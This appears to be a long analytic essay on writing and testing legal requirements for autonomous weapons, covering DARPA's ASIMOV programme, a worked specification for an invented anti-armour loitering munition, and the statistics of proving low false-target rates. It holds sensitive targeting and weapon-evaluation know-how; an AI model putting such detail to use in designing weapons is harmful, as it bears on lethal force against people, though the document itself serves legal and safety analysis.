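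The longer-lasting problem for a tester is knowing the right answer. A tester can walk up to a vehicle and see whether it is a tank. For terms that need context, a tester may later learn from records whether soldiers were using a school. For terms that need judgment, a tester can only compare the system's answer with another person's judgment, and Zurek and colleagues accept that equally reasonable commanders may disagree about the same strike. Suppose two legal officers watch 100 staged encounters and agree on 85. If a model then matches one of them 90 times, it may only have learned that officer's habits.

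Designers can hide such a judgment inside a rule. Arkin's damage table turns proportionality into a lookup that gives the same answer every time, but somebody still had to decide that a target at the second level of need justifies low damage. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes legal instruments that software evaluates when an autonomous system acts, with semantic evaluation alongside clauses that have fixed answers. Semantic evaluation might handle "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", but the proof would not cover its answer, which would be one more input with an error rate.

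### ASIMOV: scoring instead of proving

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is trying to measure how well autonomous weapons follow ethical norms. In December 2024 it announced seven contracts under a programme called ASIMOV (DARPA, 2024). The contractors develop benchmarks that military testers can use to score how ethically difficult a scenario is and how ready a system is to handle it. They do not build weapons or write algorithms for them. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* describes two phases over 24 months. The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said at the start, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." DARPA's *ASIMOV* page describes the programme's aims but gives no results.

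The contractors have published some of their methods. CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. Its chief technology officer calls this "a new mathematics of ethics" in a press release from its partner Duality. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Kitware, another of the seven contractors, give a fuller account of their method in *REBAR*. They broke five principles for military AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) down into 135 "observables" that a simulator can score as pass or fail. They demonstrated the method on a simulated quadrotor that searches an area for assets such as a mobile radar and reports them.

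In their vehicle-detection example, the system passes if it detects the vehicle in at least half of the frames in which it is in view. Difficulty depends on the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, so what they call ethical difficulty is mostly the difficulty of seeing in this example. Arkin's team had to assume accurate perception, but here testers can run the same mission with the real recogniser and again with perfect information from the simulator, and see how many failures come from perception.

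A system's score on a run is the difficulty of the easiest item it passed, and its confidence is the share of items it passed. In a worked example from Diller and colleagues, a system passes items of difficulty 30, 80 and 50 on its first run, so it scores 30 with 100 per cent confidence. On the second run it fails the easiest item, and its score rises to 50 while its confidence falls to about 67 per cent. They report both figures for this reason, but a buyer who looked only at the score would reward a system for failing an easy test. In a discrimination requirement, that test might be recognising an ambulance in clear weather.

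*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) comes from the University of New South Wales, which also holds an ASIMOV contract. It assumes that suitable ethical measures already exist and proposes combining them, with each weighted by how much it varies in simulation. In the paper's example, if casualties stay high in every scenario, they should count for less in the decision. That may help a planner choose between options that are equally bad on that measure, but it would be a poor basis for a legal limit, because civilian deaths matter no less when every option causes them.

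### What proponents reply

Arkin's main answer to critics is that they should compare the machine with soldiers, not with perfection. His research hypothesis was that robots could behave more ethically on the battlefield than people do now. The Tornado shooting gives this idea some support, because the Patriot crew fired to protect themselves, while an unmanned weapon could wait if its owners were willing to lose it. American officials made a related argument at the United Nations in 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon*. They argued that automation can make force more precise, and one said that human judgment in war is often flawed even when it is lawful. Both claims are empirical, and testing them would mean putting soldiers and machines through the same encounters and counting the errors each made with protected people, which the governor's demonstrations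 did not attempt.

Zurek and colleagues handle the terms that need judgment differently. Their model makes each legal test a separate module, so a commander could judge proportionality personally and use the software only to find the least harmful way to strike. The commander stays legally responsible either way. This division would leave engineers mainly with symbols such as "military vehicle", whose error rates they can measure. But the commander would need enough time and information to make the remaining judgments, and the Patriot crews had little of either.

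## Writing a testable requirement for an anti-armour munition

A purchasing contract cannot usefully require a weapon to "attack only military objectives", because no trial could show whether the weapon had met that requirement. An engineer has to replace it with narrower requirements about particular vehicles, places and error rates. The example in this section uses an invented anti-armour munition and invented figures.

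Suppose an army launches ten of these munitions over a farming district. Each carries one warhead, an infrared camera, a small radar and software trained to recognise targets. The munitions circle over an area 8 kilometres by 5 for at most 30 minutes, and each dives on the first vehicle that meets its criteria. The dive takes 12 seconds. An officer can send a recall signal, but nobody approves individual targets.

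The munition resembles a hypothetical case that Sari bases on a real weapon, the Israeli SPICE-250 guided munition. A pilot ordinarily assigns a target to each SPICE-250, but Sari imagines sending one to search an area for whole categories of vehicle. He contrasts it with the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles an area and dives on enemy radars. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, the feature that defines its targets. Even this method is imperfect, since anti-radiation weapons may home in on civilian radars, as Wood (2026) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. A camera detects only proxies for the legal category, such as the outline of a turret or the heat of an engine, so its reliability depends on how closely they match that category.

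### The requirements

The engineer should first choose the encounter as the unit for counting errors. An encounter lasts from when a munition has a vehicle in view until it attacks or moves on, however many camera frames that takes. A supplier might prefer to report errors per frame, which would look much better. Suppose the recogniser mislabels a bus as a target in 1 per cent of frames, the munition sees 20 frames of the bus, and any single mislabelled frame can trigger a dive. If errors were independent between frames, the chance of attacking the bus would be about 18 per cent.

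| Requirement | Measure | Ground truth | Pass condition | Left to the commander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target types:** six listed types of tank and tracked fighting vehicle, only while moving | Detection rate for each type | Test range's record of which vehicle was where | At least 95% for every type | Whether these types are military objectives in this operation |
| **Operating envelope:** open farmland, dry ground, visibility over 3 km, day or night, inside the box, for 30 minutes | All the rates in this table, separately for each condition; place and time of each attack | Weather instruments, surveyed positions, clock | Every limit met in every condition; no attack outside the box or the time limit | Whether the district fits the envelope today |
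| **Ambulance** | False target rate, for civilian and armoured ambulances | Range record | At most 0.05% | Where medical units are working |
| **Bus** | False target rate | Range record | At most 0.05% | Whether a bus route or an evacuation crosses the box |
| **Tractor** | False target rate, with and without trailers | Range record | At most 0.1% | What farm work is under way |
| **Disabled armoured vehicle with surrendering crew** | False target rate | Script given to the crew; an observer beside the vehicle | At most 0.1% | Whether surrenders are likely |
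| **Abstaining in doubt** | Share of unclear encounters that end in an attack | Panel that agrees the vehicle cannot be identified from the images | At most 1% | How much certainty the operation calls for |
| **Aborting** | Share of staged events after which the munition breaks off | Time-stamped range recordings | At least 99% of events more than 3 seconds before impact | How much damage to accept; when to recall |

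### Target types

The list contains only vehicles that are military by nature, because a camera can seldom show what the enemy is using a vehicle for. *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller's comparison of autonomous weapons with soldiers, breaks the task of sparing a parked civilian lorry into four steps. The attacker must recognise it as a vehicle, as a lorry, as a civilian lorry, and as one carrying building supplies rather than ammunition. The munition usually could not complete the last step from the air. If it must never attack lorries, it can stop at the second step, but it will also spare every lorry carrying ammunition.

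Trabucco and Heller recommend this kind of restriction for cases a weapon can't assess. They say that limiting the weapon to categories that are unquestionably targetable would "essentially guarantee" that it does not violate distinction. That is true only if the recogniser never confuses the categories. Taking lorries off the list stops the munition from attacking anything it labels a lorry, but it could still attack a lorry that it labels a tank.

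In the example, the engineer also leaves the enemy army's troop carriers off the list, because the enemy's medical service uses the same hull for its ambulances. The commander still has to confirm that the listed types are lawful targets in this operation, since peacekeepers in the district might drive armoured vehicles.

Armies already write technical limits of this kind. According to Sari, NATO's target selection standards specify how accurately a sensor must locate a target, how large the target must be, and whether it is stationary or moving. For a learned recogniser, the requirement must also specify that the model in use is the one the testers measured. Sari warns that if a weapon adjusted its own target profiles or thresholds, it would be hard to tell whether the weapon was applying the operator's legal classification or making a new one.

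### The operating envelope

The munition has to meet each limit separately in each condition, because an average can hide a dangerous error rate in one of them. Suppose the limit for false targets is 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the tractor encounters happen at dusk, and the munition mislabels 1 per cent of tractors at dusk and none at other times. Its average false target rate is 0.1 per cent, so it would pass if testers looked only at the average. A commander who launched it at dusk would then get ten times the error rate the specification allows.

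Ordinary navigation software can keep the munition inside the box, and engineers can check that software against a written specification. But being inside the box does not make a vehicle a lawful target. In 2009, appeal judges in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, rejected an attempt to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. Sari cites the ruling to support his view that attackers must verify the particular object.

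The box and the time limit reduce the number of protected vehicles the munitions encounter. According to Sari, the ICRC wants to limit target types, area and duration because verification before launch is realistic only for a small area and a short time.

The district can fall outside the envelope within hours if the harvest starts or a nearby town is evacuated. No test can determine in advance whether this will happen, so the specification has to describe the envelope in terms that an officer can check on the day.

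### A false target rate for each protected class

A single false target rate for all protected vehicles would not account for how many people each vehicle carries. Suppose the munitions meet 300 tractors, each with one driver, and 20 buses, each with 30 people aboard, and that an attack kills everyone in the vehicle. At a rate of 0.1 per cent for both, the expected number of deaths is 0.3 in tractors and 0.6 in buses. The table limits the rate for buses to 0.05 per cent, which makes the expected deaths equal.

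Ambulances have the same low limit because the law gives medical vehicles special protection, and armoured ones are among the protected vehicles most likely to look like targets. A painted red cross may not show on an infrared camera, so testers need to find out how the munition performs when it can't detect the emblem.

Some anti-tank weapons search for vehicles by their sound or ground vibrations, and Wood notes that such weapons may mistake farm or construction machinery for armour. A camera and radar would have their own weaknesses, and no list of protected classes covers everything on a country road, so testers should also use vehicles that the developers have never seen, such as an old fire engine or a combine harvester towing its cutting bar on a trailer.

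Attacking the disabled vehicle with a surrendering crew can be unlawful even if the recogniser identifies the vehicle correctly. The tank may remain a military objective, since the enemy could recover and repair it, but the law protects its surrendering crew. Wood thinks machines can recognise the accepted signs of surrender, such as raised hands or a white flag. He also argues that what attackers should recognise depends on the information they can reasonably get, so the law requires more of a soldier clearing a trench than of a pilot overhead.

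If a specification applied that argument by counting a surrender only when it was visible in the munition's own images, a worse camera would make the requirement easier to pass. The table therefore takes the ground truth from an observer standing beside the vehicle. If the munition attacks despite a surrender, testers can check its images to see whether the recogniser missed a visible surrender or the camera never showed it. Wood's answer to poor sensors is to restrict where commanders use them, and these results would show when to do so.

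The engineer can also avoid most of the problem by forbidding attacks on stationary vehicles, as the table does. A disabled tank does not move, so the munition would not attack it and would not need to interpret gestures. But the munition would also not attack parked tanks, and enemy drivers who learned the rule could avoid attack by stopping. The rule would not protect a crew who surrendered while their vehicle was still moving.

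### Abstaining in doubt

The munition abstains when its score for "listed armoured vehicle" is below a threshold, when the camera and radar give conflicting results, or when the vehicle resembles nothing in the training data. The 95 per cent detection rate keeps it from abstaining too often, because every real target it passes over counts as a missed detection.

Sari accepts that a weapon implements the Protocol's presumptions in cases of doubt if it does not attack when its confidence is below a set threshold. He cites the legal scholar Damian Copeland, who disagrees. Copeland thinks words such as "doubt" refer to human thought, so a state may insist that people carry out this part of the law. Sari replies that the presumption governs what must happen when information is insufficient, not who must apply it. For him, the remaining question is whether a reasonable commander would accept the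 threshold. Even on his reading, the law gives the engineer a reason to include a threshold but does not set its value.

Calibration doesn't supply the value either, because it holds only for the mix of vehicles on which engineers measured it. Suppose that half of the vehicles in the test were real targets, and that target labels with a score of 0.95 were right 95 times in 100. A vehicle with that score was 19 times as likely to be a target as to be protected. In a district where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, the odds that a vehicle is a target are 1 to 99 before the munition's software scores it. A score of 0.95 multiplies those odds by 19, which makes them 19 to 99, or a chance of only about 16 per cent.

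In that district, an object would need a score of about 0.9995 on the original scale to have a 95 per cent chance of being a real target. The specification should therefore state the lowest share of real targets for which the threshold is valid. The commander then has to estimate the share in the district from intelligence, because nothing in the munition can provide it.

### Aborting

Sari regards verification as a duty that continues until the engagement, so a correct label at the start of the dive is not enough. The munition has to break off if its tracker loses the vehicle, the vehicle stops, the score drops below the threshold, a person on foot or a protected vehicle comes within 50 metres, or the officer sends the recall signal. Sari reports that the Norwegian manual similarly requires attackers who lose sight of a person to identify that person again. The Harpy also breaks off automatically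 if the radar it is attacking stops transmitting.

Testers can stage each of these events and record whether the munition turns away. They might drive a remotely controlled bus towards the target six seconds before impact, or switch off the target's engine. In the last three seconds the example munition is too low and fast to turn, so the pass condition excludes that period. The munition will hit a bus that comes round a bend two seconds before impact, even if the recogniser identifies the bus correctly, and the commander has to take that risk into account before launch.

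The 50-metre rule also deals with part of the law on proportionality. Sari argues that nobody can fully assess the expected civilian harm until the weapon has selected its target, and he describes three ways to handle this. The weapon can send information back to a person, which slows the attack. It can weigh the harm without human input, which he says is beyond current systems. Or it can be programmed to break off the attack whenever civilians might be at risk, which avoids the judgement but makes the weapon much less useful.

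He adds that avoiding all harm to civilian objects is harder than avoiding harm to civilians. In the farming district, for example, almost any vehicle will be near a barn, a fence or an irrigation pump. If the munition had to avoid damaging any of these, it would hardly ever attack, so the commander has to decide before launch how much such damage is acceptable.

### Why one accuracy figure will not do

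A supplier could summarise all these trials in one accuracy figure, the share of encounters in which the munition labels the vehicle correctly. Suppose an earlier version of the munition, with a detection rate of 95 per cent and a false target rate of 1 per cent, has 10,000 encounters at each of two locations. Half of the vehicles at the first location are military, compared with 1 per cent at the second. A nomination here is a decision to dive.

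| | Half military | One in a hundred military |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real targets nominated | 4,750 of 5,000 | 95 of 100 |
| Protected vehicles nominated | 50 of 5,000 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Share of nominations that are correct | 99% | 49% |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 99% |

Accuracy is higher in the second place, even though more than half of the nominations there are wrong. This is because most vehicles there are protected and the munition correctly ignores nearly all of them. A broken munition that never nominated anything would score exactly 99 per cent, slightly above the working one's 98.96 per cent.

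Whether the munition meets Norway's "more likely than not" standard also depends on what share of the vehicles in an area are military. If the 1 per cent error rate applied equally to every protected vehicle, the average nomination would easily meet the standard where half of the vehicles are military, but would narrowly miss it where one in a hundred is.

Published accuracy claims often give only one figure. Trabucco and Heller argue that machines may already outperform soldiers at some tasks, citing a security scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying through a doorway "with nearly 95 percent accuracy". The figure doesn't show how often the scanner raises an alarm for an unarmed person. Working out how many of its alarms are false requires that rate and the share of people who carry weapons.

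Reducing the false target rate to 0.1 per cent raises the share of correct nominations to about 91 per cent where one vehicle in a hundred is military. But if the ten munitions meet 500 protected vehicles between them, the chance of at least one false target is still 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. Halving their time over the box would halve the encounters and lower the chance to about 22 per cent. Keeping the chance to 1 per cent over all 500 encounters would require a false target rate of about one in 50,000, which would take a very large number of trials to demonstrate.

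The 39 per cent also assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when all ten munitions carry the same recogniser. Suppose that one district in ten has an unusual type of tractor, and that the munitions mislabel 1 per cent of protected vehicles there but make no errors elsewhere. The average rate is still 0.1 per cent, but in the district with the unusual tractors at least one error is almost certain, and the expected number is five. A commander needs to know which kind of district the munitions will be used in, and can't learn this from an average rate.

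### How much error the law tolerates

The limits in the example are invented because the law sets none. Hughes, a legal scholar who studied deep learning in target recognition around 2019, found nothing in the commentary on the Protocol or in case law about how much confidence the ban on indiscriminate attacks requires. Writers on autonomous weapons disagree about how to fill this gap in the law.

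Wood argues that distinction restricts attacks, not weapons. His main example is an enemy command centre that has five to ten civilian staff inside and is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. An attacker can use a bomb that would kill everyone in the building or a drone that shoots people it recognises as soldiers. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five of the civilians. Wood concludes that using the drone is lawful, because the attacker directs it at the command centre and the expected deaths are proportionate. He thinks the law would require the attacker to choose the drone, because it does less harm than the bomb.

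This argument can set a maximum false target rate, but only for one operation. Suppose a commander judges that the military advantage would justify an expected loss of one protected vehicle. If the munitions will meet 500 protected vehicles, the highest acceptable rate is 0.2 per cent, and if they will meet 5,000, it is 0.02 per cent. An engineer who signs a contract years earlier knows neither the military advantage nor the number of encounters, but can still state the measured rate so that the commander can calculate how many encounters with protected vehicles would be acceptable.

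The argument is less convincing for the munition than for the drone, because the command centre was a known military objective before launch and a farming district is not one. Wood considers anti-tank weapons in areas with construction vehicles, and treats their mistakes as a risk to weigh against the value of destroying the armour. But a munition that dives on a tractor in an empty field is not attacking anything military nearby, so it is hard to call the driver's death incidental. Wood himself calls a core claim of his article controversial.

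Sari's reading points to a different number, the chance that this particular vehicle is a target. He thinks the certainty required varies with what is at stake, so an engineer could write it as a formula. If H is the harm of a wrong attack and A is the benefit of a correct one, the munition should attack only when the chance is above H ÷ (A + H). If the harm is weighted at 19 times the benefit, the threshold is 95 per cent. But no court or manual gives 19 as the right ratio, and the ratio would change with the target.

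Sari adds that, other things being equal, the duty requires operators to be involved where they could feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine. Suppose an officer who checked each image for five seconds would prevent half of the false attacks without losing many targets. Without that check, the munition would fall short of the duty even at a rate of 0.1 per cent. If jamming made the check impossible, or the delay let every target escape, using the same munition unchecked at the same rate might be acceptable.

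Wood and Sari disagree partly about what counts as one attack. Wood treats everything after launch as a process that the soldier set in motion, like the flight of a shell. Sari notes that writers place the start of an attack at different points, from switching the weapon on to its selection of a particular target. The requirement should limit the expected harm over the whole operation if the launch is the attack, or the chance that a nomination is wrong if each dive is an attack.

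A munition can do well on one measure and badly on the other. At a false target rate of 0.1 per cent, with five armoured vehicles among about 500 protected ones, about nine in ten nominations would be correct, far above Norway's standard. But a commander might refuse to launch because of the 39 per cent chance of hitting a protected vehicle. A specification that sets limits for both measures would not depend on which side is right about the law.

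Trabucco and Heller would base the permitted error rate on that of human soldiers. They argue that soldiers make many mistakes under stress, noise and lack of sleep, and tend to see an unknown vehicle as an enemy because they expect to meet enemies. In one case in Afghanistan, American soldiers mistook the sickles of women cutting grass for guns. They killed one person and injured four, all aged between six and 17. If machines would make fewer such errors, banning them would lead to more deaths.

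Trabucco and Heller's statistics don't provide a baseline for the false target rate, however. They report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost in the 1991 Gulf War, and that misidentification caused nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Both figures are shares of losses, while a false target rate is a share of encounters. Calculating that rate for the Gulf War would mean dividing the 27 vehicles by the number of times American crews had another American vehicle in view, which was probably very large. Friendly fire's share of the losses may be high partly because the Iraqis destroyed so few vehicles. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody has systematically compared people and machines, and call for research that would.

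Such research could provide a useful limit, but munitions that matched the soldiers' error rate could still cause more harm. A tank crew might encounter 20 protected vehicles in a day, while the ten munitions encounter 500 in half an hour. At the same false target rate, the munitions would make 25 times as many mistakes.

Hughes argues that no rate, however good, would be enough on its own. He concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning to recognise targets unless the software can understand the context of a targeting decision and people can understand how it reached its answer. He allows that some very narrow uses could be lawful. He worries that a recogniser can appear to work as intended when it does not, which also makes it harder for operators, commanders and legal reviewers to do their duties.

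As a requirement, this sets conditions on the software but does not specify an error rate. It could favour an explainable munition that mislabels 2 per cent of tractors over an opaque one that mislabels 0.01 per cent, which would be hard to justify because it would put more tractor drivers at risk. But the 0.01 per cent figure holds only in the conditions that testers measured. If the opaque munition had learned to recognise tanks by their dust trails, it might perform very well on dry ground and fail after rain, and nobody would know why. Hughes's objection is therefore strongest near the edges of the operating envelope and weaker where testers have covered the conditions thoroughly. His view of the technology also reflects what was available in 2019.

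A government buying the munition would have to choose the limits itself. Conroy (2024) told a Red Cross conference, in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, that what counts as "predictable enough" is probably subjective and depends on military objectives. She wants governments to require weapons that protect civilians better, and testers to build their measures and scenarios around factors relevant to humanitarian law. For the invented munition, an official would have to approve the 0.1 per cent and record the number of encounters and the mix of vehicles used to set it, so that a commander could tell when those assumptions no longer held.

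## How many trials would show that the requirement is met

Testers can fly the invented anti-armour munition, without a live warhead, past a tractor and record whether it starts to dive. Each pass is one trial. The specification allows a false target rate of at most 0.1 per cent. A hundred passes without an error would show very little, because a munition with a rate of 1 per cent, ten times the limit, would still have more than a one-in-three chance of making no errors.

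### A test that allows no errors

Let p be the munition's true false target rate. The chance that it ignores one tractor is 1 − p, and the chance that it ignores n tractors in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that each trial is independent of the others and has the same chance of an error. For a munition exactly at the limit, p is 0.001. Suppose the buyer wants such a munition to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing:

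0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The test therefore needs 2,995 trials without an error. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that the test would pass a munition at or above the limit at most one time in 20. It does not mean that a munition that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being within the limit, because that chance also depends on how good the munition was expected to be before the test.

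The zero-error test rejects many good munitions. The table shows what happens if the buyer allows one or two errors, and how often a munition with one-tenth of the maximum allowed error rate would pass.

| Errors allowed | Trials needed for 95% confidence | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 97% |

The buyer has to choose a row before testing starts. If testers plan for no errors but would extend the test to 4,742 trials if they saw one, a munition with an error rate exactly at the limit has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

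Stricter limits require proportionally more trials. The 0.05 per cent limit for buses and ambulances requires 5,990 error-free trials for each class. A limit of 1 in 50,000, which would keep the chance of any false target in 500 encounters to 1 per cent, requires about 150,000.

### A separate count for each condition

The munition has to meet its limits in every condition, so testers can't spread 2,995 trials across the whole operating envelope. Suppose the army divides the envelope into 20 conditions, such as dusk with standing crops or midday over bare soil. Each would get about 150 trials, and 150 clean trials show only that the rate is below about 2 per cent, 20 times the limit. Running 2,995 trials in each condition would take 59,900 trials. At 200 trials a day, that is about 300 days of flying for tractors alone.

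The buyer doesn't need a higher confidence level to allow for running 20 tests, because a munition that is unfit at dusk must still pass the dusk test and has at most a 5 per cent chance of doing so, however many other tests it passes. The supplier has a greater problem. A munition with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 in every condition would have about one chance in 400 of completing all 59,900 trials without an error. A realistic plan would allow some errors in each condition and so need even more trials.

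### Why video frames are not trials

The frames from one pass show the same tractor from nearly the same angle and in the same light, so if the recogniser mislabels one frame, it will probably mislabel others. A supplier that counted each frame as a trial could reach 2,995 in a morning, with thirty passes of about 100 frames each, but those trials would not be independent.

Suppose the correlation between frames in a pass is 0.5. If errors are rare and one frame is wrong, any other frame in that pass has roughly an even chance of being wrong too. When m results in a group have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. With 100 frames in a pass, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. Dividing 2,995 by 50.5 gives an effective sample of about 59 trials.

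Fifty-nine trials without an error show only that the error rate is below about 5 per cent. Converting frames to independent trials is approximate, because the formula describes averages rather than unbroken runs of successes. At a correlation of 0.5 between frames, a pass counts as at most two independent trials however many frames it contains, so a faster camera would not raise that limit.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply a similar rule to a self-driving car's safety monitor, counting each decision as one trial, not each camera or lidar sample. They add that even successive decisions may be linked, so independence is at best an approximation.

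Whole passes can be linked in the same way if they share a tractor, driver and afternoon. Salako and Muhammad modelled such links by letting the chance of a failure depend on the previous result. They then calculated the lowest confidence that an assessor with some doubt about independence could justify after a long run without failures. That confidence rose at first, but eventually fell towards zero as successes accumulated. Persistent easy conditions can produce such a run even when the true failure rate is too high, so the run may be stronger evidence about the conditions than about the software. The earlier *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) also treats the chance of failing straight after a failure as a separate unknown.

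Testers can reduce these links by varying the tractor, the route and the day, and by randomizing the order of trials. This makes each trial slower and more expensive, which is one reason a supplier would prefer to count frames.

### Where testing stops being feasible

The best-known results on the limits of testing concern much smaller failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered systems such as digital flight controls, which might be required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would expect to wait about 114 years. Butler and Finelli assumed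 that every input has the same chance of causing a failure and that inputs are independent, and they pointed out that the task is even harder if the chance varies over time.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows how little a test without failures can predict about software's future reliability. If the failure rate is constant, the tests represent actual use, and the assessor has no prior opinion about the rate, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. The assessor would have to observe a billion hours without a failure before concluding that the software has an even chance of running for another billion without one.

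Their formula also applies approximately to the munition. After t₀ clean trials, the chance that the next t are also clean is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). With 2,995 clean trials and 500 further encounters, that chance is about 86 per cent. A munition that had just passed its test would therefore have about a 14 per cent chance of selecting at least one protected vehicle in its first large operation.

In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. The calculation treats each mile as an independent trial with the same risk, and the human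 death rate as a known, fixed number. Kalra and Paddock say the second assumption is optimistic, since human driving changes and the figure for one year is only an estimate.

Showing that a machine is better than people takes far more testing than showing that it meets a fixed limit. The cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent improvement over human drivers, if the improvement is real. The same formula can be applied to Trabucco and Heller's proposal to judge weapons by comparison with soldiers. If soldiers mistook 1 protected vehicle in 1,000 for a target and the munition mistook 0.8 in 1,000, demonstrating the difference would take about 124,000 encounters with protected vehicles, even if researchers already knew the soldiers' rate exactly.

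Testing can establish whether the munition meets its own limit, which is outside this infeasible range. Butler and Finelli call a system ultra-reliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, and of low reliability if it fails more than once in 1,000 hours. If ten munitions met a total of 500 protected vehicles in half an hour, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about one false selection per ten flying hours, which is 100 times the threshold for low reliability. Such testing is costly because it must cover many conditions and each encounter must be staged.

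A supplier could get by with fewer trials by combining two sensors and testing each separately, but only if the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose the camera and the radar each mistake 3 per cent of tractors for targets, and the munition dives only when both detect a target. If their errors are independent, the combined rate is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09 per cent, just inside the limit. Showing that each sensor's rate is below 3 per cent takes only 99 clean trials. But if the same tractors confuse both sensors, the combined rate could be as high as 3 per cent.

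Both 1993 papers reject this shortcut for software. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and joint errors were far more common than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others for every version. A tractor with a long metal boom may be such an input for the munition, so testers have to measure the rate of joint errors directly.

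### Ways to need fewer live trials

A computer simulation can generate a million tractor encounters overnight, but relying on it adds the assumption that the recogniser makes errors about as often on simulated images as on real ones. More runs do nothing to support this assumption. If the simulator shows tractor engines as cooler than they really are, a million runs will give a precise but wrong estimate of the real error rate.

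Testers could check the simulator by rebuilding real encounters in it and comparing the results. But at an error rate of 1 in 1,000, 500 real encounters would produce half an error on average, too few to show whether the simulator predicts errors correctly. Testers could instead compare the recogniser's scores, or its errors in fog, where they are common, and then assume that any agreement also holds where errors are rare.

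Recent work has not removed this assumption. Salako and Muhammad note that methods that speed up exposure to rare dangerous situations typically need validated simulation models, detailed failure data or a full statement of prior beliefs. They cite Zhao and colleagues, who call for claims about simulation fidelity to have a stronger statistical foundation. They also discuss simulating what would have happened if a car's safety monitor had not intervened, and accept that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive. The REBAR method, developed under DARPA's ASIMOV programme, can be used to find how many simulated failures come from perception, but not how often perception would fail on a real road. A buyer would need real images from the munition's own sensor, paired with simulated versions.

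**Deliberate sampling of hard cases.** Testers can stage difficult encounters more often than they occur in use and correct for this afterwards. Suppose that 1 tractor in 50 tows a machine with a long boom, and that the munition makes all its errors on these tractors. The overall error rate is then at most 0.1 per cent if the error rate on tractors with booms is at most 5 per cent, and 59 trials without an error are enough to show that.

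The saving depends on two assumptions that the 59 trials do not test. The first is that the estimated share of tractors with booms is correct. If that share rises to 1 in 10 at harvest, a 5 per cent error rate on them gives an overall error rate of 0.5 per cent. The second is that ordinary tractors cause no errors. Confirming that they cause very few would take thousands of trials with ordinary tractors, so this method is better at finding a weakness than at proving that there are no others.

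In a sequential test, the results so far determine whether testing continues. It can reject a bad munition early, since one that makes three errors in the first 100 trials has no realistic chance of passing. Approving a good one still takes at least 2,995 error-free trials, because a munition with an error rate at the limit would have more than a 5 per cent chance of completing any shorter run without an error.

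But it can make a second chance legitimate. For example, testers could accept the munition after 3,300 trials without an error or, if exactly one of those trials produced an error, after another 2,250 without one. A munition with an error rate at the limit would still have less than a 5 per cent chance of passing. One with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass about 91 per cent of the time, almost as often as in the 4,742-trial test, and would usually need only the first 3,300 trials. These figures assume that the error rate stays the same throughout the test. If testers left the dusk flights until the end, they might stop before testing the munition at dusk.

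**Bayesian inference with conservative priors.** Bayesian methods combine test results with what the assessor believed beforehand, called the prior. A full prior assigns a probability to every possible error rate, and few assessors could justify one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them.

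Suppose that earlier evidence makes an assessor 90 per cent confident that the munition's rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 if that belief is right and only just above 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong, where a bad munition has its best chance of a clean run. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the munition meets the limit is at least:

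0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ ÷ (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

This reaches 95 per cent after 830 trials, little more than a quarter of the usual number. Most of the saving comes from the prior, since an assessor who began with 50 per cent confidence would need 3,270 trials and one who began with 95 per cent would need none. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly reports that this approach could reduce test mileage for self-driving cars to a feasible level if confidence in them is already relatively high.

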